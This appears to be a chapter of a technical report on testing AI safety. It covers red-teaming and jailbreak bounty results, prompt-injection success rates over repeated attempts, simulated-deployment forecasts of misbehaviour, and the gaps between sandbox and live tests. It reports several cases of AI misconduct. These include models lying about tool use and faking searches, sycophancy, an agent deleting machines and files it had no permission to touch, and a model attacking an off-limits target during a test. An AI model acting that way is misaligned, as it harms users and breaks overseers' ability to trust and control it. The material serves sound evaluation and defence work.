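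A failed attack can also mean that the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new defence, also tried an automated attacker that learns from its successes. Against most configurations the attacker never got any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't count the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card shows how much a red-teaming result depends on the attacker. Gray Swan, a security firm, had built an automated attacker for 40 coding scenarios, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, the older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, and the stronger one in 90.93%. A separate check for injected instructions reduced the stronger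 attacker's success rate to 18.21%. Anthropic thinks this attacker had a large advantage over a real one, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used in the test.

### A defence tested in private and then in public

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers defence first with invited attackers and then with anyone who wanted to try. The classifiers are separate models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They guard against misuse by the chatbot's own user rather than against poisoned invoices, but the cycle of attack and repair is the same.

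In the private phase, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

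The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to release. Before the public phase, the researchers added many more examples of harmless requests, reset the blocking thresholds, widened the range of training examples and switched to a smaller, cheaper model. They also narrowed the rules to chemical weapons. The new version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the chatbot without classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company put a system with the improved classifiers online for a week in February 2025.

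| | Private phase | Public phase |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who passed every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The defence held for five days before anyone passed all eight questions. The two phases tested different configurations, and the improved one blocked far less, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the private test had overstated the defence's strength. Chance may also explain the single universal jailbreak. If attackers find one every 3,700 hours on average, there is a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Chance is a less likely explanation for the four participants who passed every question, though they had fewer questions to answer.

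According to Anthropic, the public phase was also easier for attackers than real misuse would be. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could watch for repeated attacks and patch the weaknesses. Leaving them unchanged made the result easier to interpret, because everyone attacked the same configuration.

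The private phase also exposed a fault that testing the classifiers alone would have missed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error outside the classifiers had let participants see up to 128 more tokens after a classifier flagged the answer.

### Later versions of the classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two new classes of attack on the earlier design and rebuilt it in three steps. They had people attack each new system rather than only replaying old attacks. They counted a break as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

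| System | High-risk breaks | Attack queries | Breaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
| First revision | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Second revision | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5 |

These counts are so small that the final version's share of the breaks would be this low about 15% of the time even if it were no stronger than the earlier design. Pooling all three newer systems gives better evidence. If all four designs were equally strong, a result as good as theirs would arise by chance only about 4% or 5% of the time. However, this calculation assumes that queries are independent and testers equally able, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between rounds.

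Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the second revision, but outside experts did, with much effort and automated tools. No one found one for the final version in about 1,736 hours of testing. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later reviewed recent use of Claude Fable 5 after a researcher claimed to have broken its safeguards, and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed them to obtain truly dangerous content. This is the developer's own finding, and a review can miss attacks that the safeguards also missed.

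### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% after one attempt, 9.6% after ten and 63% after 100. An agent that resists 99% of attacks would therefore probably fail at least once against someone who sends 100 different ones.

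Some system cards now report attack success rates after different numbers of attempts, so readers can check the assumption that attempts are independent. In the table, the figures for Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from two versions of a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, reported in Anthropic's September and July 2026 system cards. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on its February 2026 system card. The table can't be used to rank the models because the tests differ.

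| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |

Success rises with more attempts in every row, but more slowly than it would if attempts were independent, probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If the average success rate is 1% at one attempt, the rate at 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1%, if the same scenarios break every time, to 63%, if attempts are independent and every scenario is equally easy to break. Developers therefore have to measure the success rate for repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one. Attackers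 who learn from their failures may do better still.

It also helps to report how many scenarios an attacker broke. In the coding test, only 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but they were spread over 27 of the 40 scenarios, so a persistent attacker could break most of the scenarios.

The relevant number of attempts depends on the attack. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely, but that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Those emails are not independent attempts, because the attack may work on nearly all recipients or nearly none if they all use the same configuration.

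Not all developers publish such figures. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, Anthropic reported results for several different numbers of attempts, OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection result for its Gemini 3 models.

### When patches generalise

Patches often stop more than the attacks that prompted them. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers on 5,681 attacks built with methods they had left out of the training examples. The protected model refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The public attackers still got through, because they could keep trying until they found one of the few attacks that worked.

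Newer models also resist attacks in settings they have not seen. Anthropic's July card reports a test in 129 browser environments kept out of training. Attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5, both without extra safeguards. Part of this improvement may reflect the choice of attacks. The September card reports that testers first developed the attacks in its version of the test against the older Opus 4.7, so the attacks may work better on older models.

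Gray Swan's benchmark offers another check, because the firm updates it with attacks from new competitions. Dziemian (2026) reports that in one competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and broke every model. Anthropic's September results from the benchmark covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks than its July results, and the success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The older attacks had made Opus 5 look safer, but much of its resistance carried over to the newer ones, since most rival models had rates between 24% and 53% in September.

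Attacks can also make the models they were developed against look less safe than equally safe models that attackers did not target. Attackers often tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking, so Anthropic leaves models that were targets in the competitions out of its comparison.

The office company can measure how well its patch generalises by withholding some attacks from the engineers who write it. It could split the 60 successful invoices into two groups of 30, show the engineers only one group, and then run both groups several times on the old and new configurations. If the attack success rate falls from 80% to 0% on the studied invoices and from 80% to 20% on the others, three-quarters of the improvement carried over. If the rate on the others stays near 80%, the patch works only on the invoices the engineers studied.

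The company can keep near-copies of an attack in the same group by dividing the invoices by tester. Cunningham and colleagues similarly evaluated their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose work was never in the training data. They also used those exchanges to choose the weights of two classifiers in a combined score, so the combined result is slightly in-sample. Equal weights worked nearly as well, so the bias is probably small.

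Even a patch that generalises can weaken the agent somewhere else. In Anthropic's September tests, a classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking handed many requests over from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The older coding attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% with this handover. Sonnet 5, which had no handover in that test, stayed at about 0.3%, so the handover probably caused most of the increase. The old attacks are still worth rerunning after every patch because they can expose faults the patch introduced.

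New attacks are still necessary, but an agent may be vulnerable even if many of them fail. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to trick an AI assistant failed. He thinks developers' training against prompt injection is making such attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. For 6,000 failed attempts, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate per attempt, but only for attackers like those who had already tried.

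## Sandbox verdicts compared with live behaviour

A developer can check a sandbox test by recording its verdict before release and then measuring what the agent does in real use. Few studies have done this for safety. The largest covers ChatGPT replies, and only one, on smart lights, compares verdicts case by case.

### Replaying real conversations

GPT-5.2's skill at spotting traditional tests was one result of a larger study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their method reuses conversations that people have already had:

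1. Sample real conversations with the current model at random, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have a grading model check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
4. Treat the share of replies with each fault as a forecast of its rate after release.
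5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strictest test because the team fixed them before looking at the outcomes. The team registered a first set before the model's release and replaced it after release with forecasts from an improved simulation. It made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

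The simulation predicted well whether a fault would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, did so in 7 (54%).

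The two methods gave different results in only five of those 13 cases. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 9.

### Forecasts against last time's rates

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some faults are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any method that separates common faults from rare ones will score well. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

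Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption of no change, but it did not. They scored each method by how improbable the real counts were under its predictions. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). They point out that it did better on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But the assumption of no change is bound to do badly on faults that changed, and a developer doesn't know before release which faults will change.

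The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning called untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
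| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three rows show how useful the method can be. It predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast based on the previous rate could not have done. The forecasts in the other four rows were all too low. Of all 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, seven were too high and one was exact. The nine largest errors, measured as ratios, were all underestimates. For the two earlier models, 12 of the 18 forecasts of disallowed content were also too low. The results come from one company's models and the faults aren't independent, but in this data the simulation made models look somewhat safer than they were more often than it made them look less safe.

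The simulation also forecast rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmed because they corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes, though the correction made their own method look worse.

### Where the errors came from

The largest miss was the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common in real use as in the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 a second time, using conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. Two comparisons then separate the causes:

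- If the simulated rate still differs from the real one, the test environment must differ from production, since the model and the conversations are the same.
- If the rate changes between the older conversations and the newer ones, people's use of ChatGPT has changed.

The biggest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the software that served users, and they have since fixed this.

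Like the faults in backtesting engines, this one was not due to luck, but here it showed up in the real outcomes. The office company could run the same check by testing its current agent in the mock office on last month's real requests. If the results don't match what the agent did last month, the company should fix the mock office before using it to test the next agent.

Later versions of the simulation seem closer to production. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the error for disallowed content, but not all of the error for misaligned behaviour. However, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. Repeatedly improving a test makes it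 harder to validate, because each new version has no track record.

Even an accurate forecast applies only to the period it covers. In the earlier deployments, the rate of a typical fault changed more while one model was in use than when the next model replaced it. OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation.

Outside evaluators can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the method picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. In a companion post, OpenAI notes that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects.

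### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chat reply has no effect beyond the conversation, so a developer can safely regenerate it. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and it would be too risky to let an unreleased agent run them on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the result that the real tool would probably have returned.

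The test used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The tool simulator had four aids: the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. The measure of realism was how often another model, shown the opening of a session with one real and one simulated ending, mistook the simulated ending for the real one. This happened 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

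A result near 50% can mean that the simulation is excellent or that the judge is poor. The judge and the tool simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same blind spots. Misbehaviour rates are more direct evidence. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4's own sessions, the rates were close to the real ones.

The GPT-5.6 card compares a simulated change with a live one. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. When employees began to use the model, monitoring found increases of similar size, though the absolute rates stayed low. In one case, the agent couldn't find three virtual machines that it had permission to delete, so it picked three others without asking, shut down programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged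 that some unsaved work might be lost. Among these studies, this comparison comes closest to confirming a safety forecast for an agent, but it wasn't entirely a forecast because some of the simulated sessions began with real work by an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The record of the original session helps partly because it includes the tool failures. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. An agent whose upload fails may look for another way to send the file, including one it has no permission to use. If tools never fail in the company's mock office, the company will not see how its agent responds to failures.

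### Failures too rare to appear

Replaying conversations can't measure very rare faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations. The company therefore still uses adversarial tests and red-teaming to look for rare, severe failures.

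The ChatGPT forecasts also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, and only a single reply was graded. An office agent that opens attachments and works through many steps is unlike most of what was measured. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a new model that can do things the old one couldn't.

### A simulator, a lamp and a camera

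Zhan and colleagues measured false clearance risk in a real home. They sent the same commands to SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and to real lights controlled by Home Assistant software, then used a camera to check whether each light had changed. They first checked that the camera could distinguish on from off in the room's current light. If it couldn't, they gave the case no verdict and didn't count it as agreement.

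The simulator passed all 240 commands to a single light. Whether they passed in the home depended on what the researchers checked, and when:

| What they checked in the home | Failures among the 240 simulator passes |
|---|---|
| Recorded state at the moment the command returned | 240 |
| Recorded state after the chosen delay | 20 |
| The light itself after the chosen delay, as seen by the camera | 42 |
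| The light itself once it had settled | 0 |

All 42 failures on camera involved commands to turn a light off, and they occurred only at delays of a quarter of a second or less. The light was still on at the camera check and went off shortly afterwards. The simulator missed this because it measured success by the final state, which a real lamp takes time to reach.

The researchers chose lights because a lamp that goes off slightly late harms nobody. They give the example of a heater on a smart plug, where an agent might check too soon and wrongly report that the heater is off. Similarly, the office agent might withdraw access to a shared file and tell the employee it is private while the old link still works for another minute. But the experiment doesn't show how often such delays matter, and its 17.5% figure is not an estimate for other agents or other kinds of failure.

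The camera results so far came from fixed lists of commands. In a further 32 trials, an AI agent chose the actions itself. All 32 passed in the simulator, but the camera showed 12 failures, again only when the agent turned a light off.

### Predicting which passes would fail

The failures followed a pattern, so Zhan and colleagues tried to predict them. They grouped the commands that had passed by what was checked, whether the command was "on" or "off", and its route through the system, then calculated how often each group had failed in the earlier trials. They fixed these rates and applied them to a new setup in which opening a door switched a lamp. The passes here came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

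The prediction score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. The simpler method in the table uses only the route and the delay. The lookup table uses past delays for each device and action.

| Prediction method | First 36 trials | Next 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the software pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Route and delay only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
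| Researchers' frozen rates | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Lookup table for each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |

Trusting the pass was the worst method in both rounds, and the frozen rates beat the simpler method in all 11 sessions. This shows that a developer can use some measured failures to predict where others will occur. However, six of the eight second-round sessions produced identical results, which makes the 11 wins weaker evidence. In that round, when curtains controlled the daylight, the lookup table beat the frozen rates in seven of the eight sessions. Zhan and colleagues hypothesise that memorised delays work well when conditions stay the same and that a more structured method may work better when they change.

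### Two simulators that agree

Zhan and colleagues tried requiring a pass from two independent simulators, as a cautious developer might. They ran a second simulator, S5-HES, on 160 cases whose real outcomes they already knew. The two simulators gave the same verdict on every case that both could assess, and both passed commands that had failed on camera.

Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because a quarter of the cases dropped out. The second simulator gave no verdict on those cases because its clock was too coarse for the shortest delay. As with the five backtesting engines, agreement shows that the programs work alike, and here a real measurement showed that they were wrong in the same way.

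The researchers also tried their method in an office and a second home, with different equipment, and found no false clearances in 200 trials. In both places, the software recorded a change only after the device had confirmed it, which removes one source of error. But the cameras couldn't time events to a fraction of a second, so they could not have caught the kind of failure seen in the first home. The risk of false clearance therefore depends on the particular installation as well as the agent.

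### Copies of websites and the live web

A sandbox for web agents usually contains copies or imitations of websites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) tested three models on simulated sites and then on 70 tasks on real sites.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| On simulated sites | 48.3% | 36.8% | 3.4% |
| On real sites | 31.4% | 24.3% | 5.7% |

The two stronger models did about a third worse on real sites than on simulated ones, a drop that chance would not easily explain with 70 tasks. GPT-4o did slightly better on real sites, but the gain was only about two tasks and could easily be luck. The models ranked in the same order on both. The real tasks were not copies of the simulated ones, so part of the drop may be because the real tasks were harder.

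Real sites differ from simulated ones in ways that could cause such a drop. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that imitation sites offer few kinds of layout and interaction, while stored copies of real sites limit where an agent can go. *WAREX* (2025) reports that agents do far worse when realistic faults are added to existing benchmarks, which normally assume a stable network and perfectly working sites. Some benchmark builders try to narrow the gap. For example, the sites in *WebForge* (2026) contain real product information and images, along with pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays.

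Pages on the live web change, so yesterday's correct answer may be wrong today. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that anti-bot checks also interfere with tests, and *WebChoreArena* found that many sites block agents. A lower live score can therefore reflect an outdated answer key or a blocked connection instead of a weaker agent. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that controlled and live tests complement each other, because a fair comparison of two models requires matching conditions, which a simulation can guarantee.

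These results all measure task success, and a less successful agent is not necessarily less safe. For example, a site that blocks an agent also stops it from placing a wrong order. *SecureWebArena* (2025), which does test security, says that its simulated sites can't fully reproduce live content updates or network delays, but it gives no live results to show how much this matters.

### Simulated customers

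Many sandboxes also simulate the people an agent works for. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has a language model play a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent with 31 simulated customers and with 451 people who role-played the customers in the same 165 tasks.

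The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The 77.8% is the highest of 31 scores, so luck inflates it. If all 31 simulated customers were equally easy to serve and their errors were independent, the highest score would still be about seven points above the average. Most of the general-purpose models playing customers produced a higher success rate than people did, which is better evidence that simulation overstates the agent's success. Four models trained to imitate people produced lower rates, which the researchers attributed to poor instruction-following.

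Simulated customers were easier to serve because they were polite and gave full details at once, while real customers left out order numbers and complained when something went wrong. About 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. In a small trial, telling a model to behave more like a person made some of its habits more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

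The human customers also judged whether the agent had succeeded, and they often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic score:

- They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures.
- They considered it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that the benchmark had marked as passes.

The automatic score was therefore too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. The customers' judgments were sometimes wrong too, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that company policy forbids.

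*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulation understated an agent's success with real people on hard tasks and overstated it on easier ones. The researchers ran each retail task five times with a simulated customer, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, for people in four countries to try. The agent succeeded for 30.8% of American participants on tasks with no simulated successes, and for only 39.0% on tasks with three out of five.

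Some of this is selection bias. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so tasks chosen for having no successes will usually do better on a retry. Averages over all six levels are less sensitive to this. The simulated average was 50% by design, and the average for Americans was 45.2%, so the simulation overstated the average by about five points.

That average combines groups with different success rates. The agent succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but for only 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested its office agent only with simulated employees could estimate the success rate accurately for some of its staff and miss that the agent serves others worse. The success rate also depended on which model played the customer, ranging from 67.0% to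 75.9% on all 115 retail tasks.

### A fault that users found

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI considers this a safety concern because it risks harming users' mental health and encouraging emotional over-reliance. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

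The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are run before release. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, their instructions covered tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI later concluded that its offline tests had been too narrow to catch the problem and that it should have paid more attention to the testers' doubts.

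The update had also passed an A/B test with real users, in which a company gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares their responses. Users responded well to the new version, which helped persuade OpenAI to release it. People often like flattery, so approval ratings can rise because of the fault the company needs to find. Live use therefore exposes a fault only if someone measures the right thing. The office company could make the same mistake by judging the agent by how satisfied employees say they are, since they may never learn that it shared a file with the wrong person.

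The GPT-4o case shows that a model can pass offline tests and a live trial and still have a fault that its developer considers serious enough to withdraw it. One case can't show how often such failures happen, because developers don't usually write post-mortems about updates that work as expected. GPT-4o was also acting as a chatbot, not as an agent.

### Tests that make a model look too dangerous

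Safety tests often overstate how frequently a model misbehaves, because testers choose situations in which it is likely to fail. Williams and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison for GPT-5.4.

| Kind of content | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures in real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
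| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

For graphic violence, the failure rate on difficult prompts was more than 1,000 times the rate in real conversations. OpenAI warns readers of its system cards not to treat such results as rates of real failure. In the last two rows, the model passed every difficult prompt but appeared to fail sometimes in real use, though the grading model may have wrongly flagged harmless replies. A test can therefore greatly overstate some risks and miss others.

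A grading rule can also mark acceptable behaviour as a failure. GPT-5.5 seemed to produce hateful content in 13.2% of difficult cases, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the score came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. The timing of a check can have a similar effect. Zhan and colleagues cite a result from SimuHome's developers in which waiting three seconds before checking the lights raised one agent's success rate from 44% to 62%.

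Some tests leave out protections that the released agent has. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately confusing tasks in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The model caused harm, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of runs. When OpenAI added the instructions that users get by default, which tell the agent when to ask for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%.

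Hacking tests can overstate danger in the same way. OpenAI selected the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and placed an easier target in the surrounding test system, which was off limits to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting and without its cyber safeguards. In ordinary use, the model would have those safeguards and rarely face a problem this hard.

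A hacking test on an undefended copy of a company's network can also overstate the danger, because on the real network staff or security software might notice the intruder and disconnect it. An agent that breaks into the copy has shown only that it can carry out the attack when nobody responds. How much the test overstates the danger depends on the real network, since some have hardly any defence.

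Testers sometimes revise a scenario until the model fails. OpenAI did this with a simulated message board full of improper requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. This is selection bias in reverse, because testers pick the worst of many scenarios instead of the best of many configurations. If the office company wrote 1,000 scenarios and kept only the 50 that fooled its agent, those 50 would help it find weaknesses to fix, but their failure rate would greatly exaggerate how often the agent fails.

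A failure in a contrived test can still point to a real danger. OpenAI built the test with the forbidden target after a real incident that centred on difficult ExploitGym problems and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 55.4% figure greatly overstates how often an ordinary user would see such an attack, but the behaviour was not just a product of the test.

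## Test procedures that limit the bias

Sandbox tests can err in either direction, so marking down every safety score by the same amount would correct some scores and make others less accurate. Developers can instead adjust each score for how much searching produced it, record every trial, reveal less about the test, limit their claims, or release the agent gradually.

### Discounts that depend on the search

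Investors routinely cut a backtest's Sharpe ratio by 50% before relying on it. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, call this rule a serious mistake. Their replacement, which they call a haircut, depends on how strong the record is and how many strategies the researcher tried. For independent tests it has three steps:

1. Multiply the annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years to get a t-statistic. Find its p-value, p₁, which is the chance that one worthless strategy would produce a result at least this extreme.
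2. Calculate the chance that at least one of N worthless strategies would do so, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)ᴺ.
3. Find the Sharpe ratio that would have this larger p-value if it came from a single test.

A Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15. A single test would give that p-value for a ratio of 0.32, so the haircut is 57%. The table shows the haircuts for three published stock strategies.

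| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | 10 tests | 50 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks that are cheap relative to earnings | 0.43 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Momentum | 0.67 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Low-risk stocks ("betting against beta") | 0.78 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

The 50% rule cuts the two stronger strategies far too much and, after 100 tests, the weakest one too little. One of the stronger strategies has a small haircut partly because its record is much longer, about 87 years compared with 49 for the other two strategies.

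The haircut corrects only for luck in selection, so it doesn't forecast live results. Assuming 200 tests, the formula would reduce the median backtest ratio of the bank products described earlier from 1.20 to about 0.73, which is still more than twice the live figure of 0.31.

To apply a similar discount to the office agent, the company would need the number of failures, the number of scenarios and the number of configurations tried. It can then calculate the highest true failure rate at which the best result would still have at least a 5% chance of looking this good. In every row below, the winning configuration failed 2% of its scenarios.

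| Failures | Scenarios | Configurations tried | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 1 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 200 | 10 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 200 | 40 | 7.0% |
| 40 | 2,000 | 40 | 3.1% |

A flat rule, such as doubling the measured failure rate, would give 4% in every row, which is too low for the first three and too high for the last. The bounds assume that the scenarios and configurations are independent and that engineers did not write fixes for particular scenarios.

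The company also has to decide how cautious to be. For finance, Harvey and Liu favour a method that limits the share of accepted strategies that are worthless. They say a stricter method, which limits the chance of accepting even one, seems right for a space mission, where one failed part can be catastrophic. Leaking a client list is closer to the failure of that part. The discount takes very little computation, but the stricter method will reject some safe agents unless the company pays for more scenarios.

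### A register of every trial

The discount requires an honest count of trials. Harvey and Liu acknowledge that they have to rely on judgement for this count, because nobody sees the full history of tests. A developer can avoid the problem by registering each trial before running it. Each entry would list the configuration, the scenarios and who will read the transcripts. The team would add the result afterwards, even if it abandons the configuration, so a missing result is easy to spot. The register could also hold forecasts made before release.

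It isn't always obvious what counts as a trial, but a workable rule is to count any run whose score could affect which configuration the company releases. This can include an engineer's quick test of a new instruction on five scenarios, or a training system's hourly score of a checkpoint. Software that runs the search can log these runs automatically, as in Gencay's trading experiments, but a team that works by hand has to remember to record them.

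The count doesn't have to be exact. If the company registers only ten of its 40 configurations, the bound in the table is 6.1% instead of 7.0%. If it registers only the winner, the bound is 4.5%, below the true rate of 5% in the earlier example. Knowing who read the transcripts matters more, because no one can detect narrow fixes from a count of trials.

The evidence that registers would help is indirect. Quantopian's staff could link repeated backtesting to disappointing results only because they knew how many backtests each author had run. A register also wouldn't prevent leakage or fix an unrealistic mock office, although the stored transcripts may help someone find those faults later.

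A company that keeps its own register can leave trials out. Because test runs use computing time, an outside auditor could look for missing trials by comparing the register with the company's usage records. This would take far more access than evaluators usually get, though OpenAI has started to open some of its records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December 2026, in which staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will work inside OpenAI. They will see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments.

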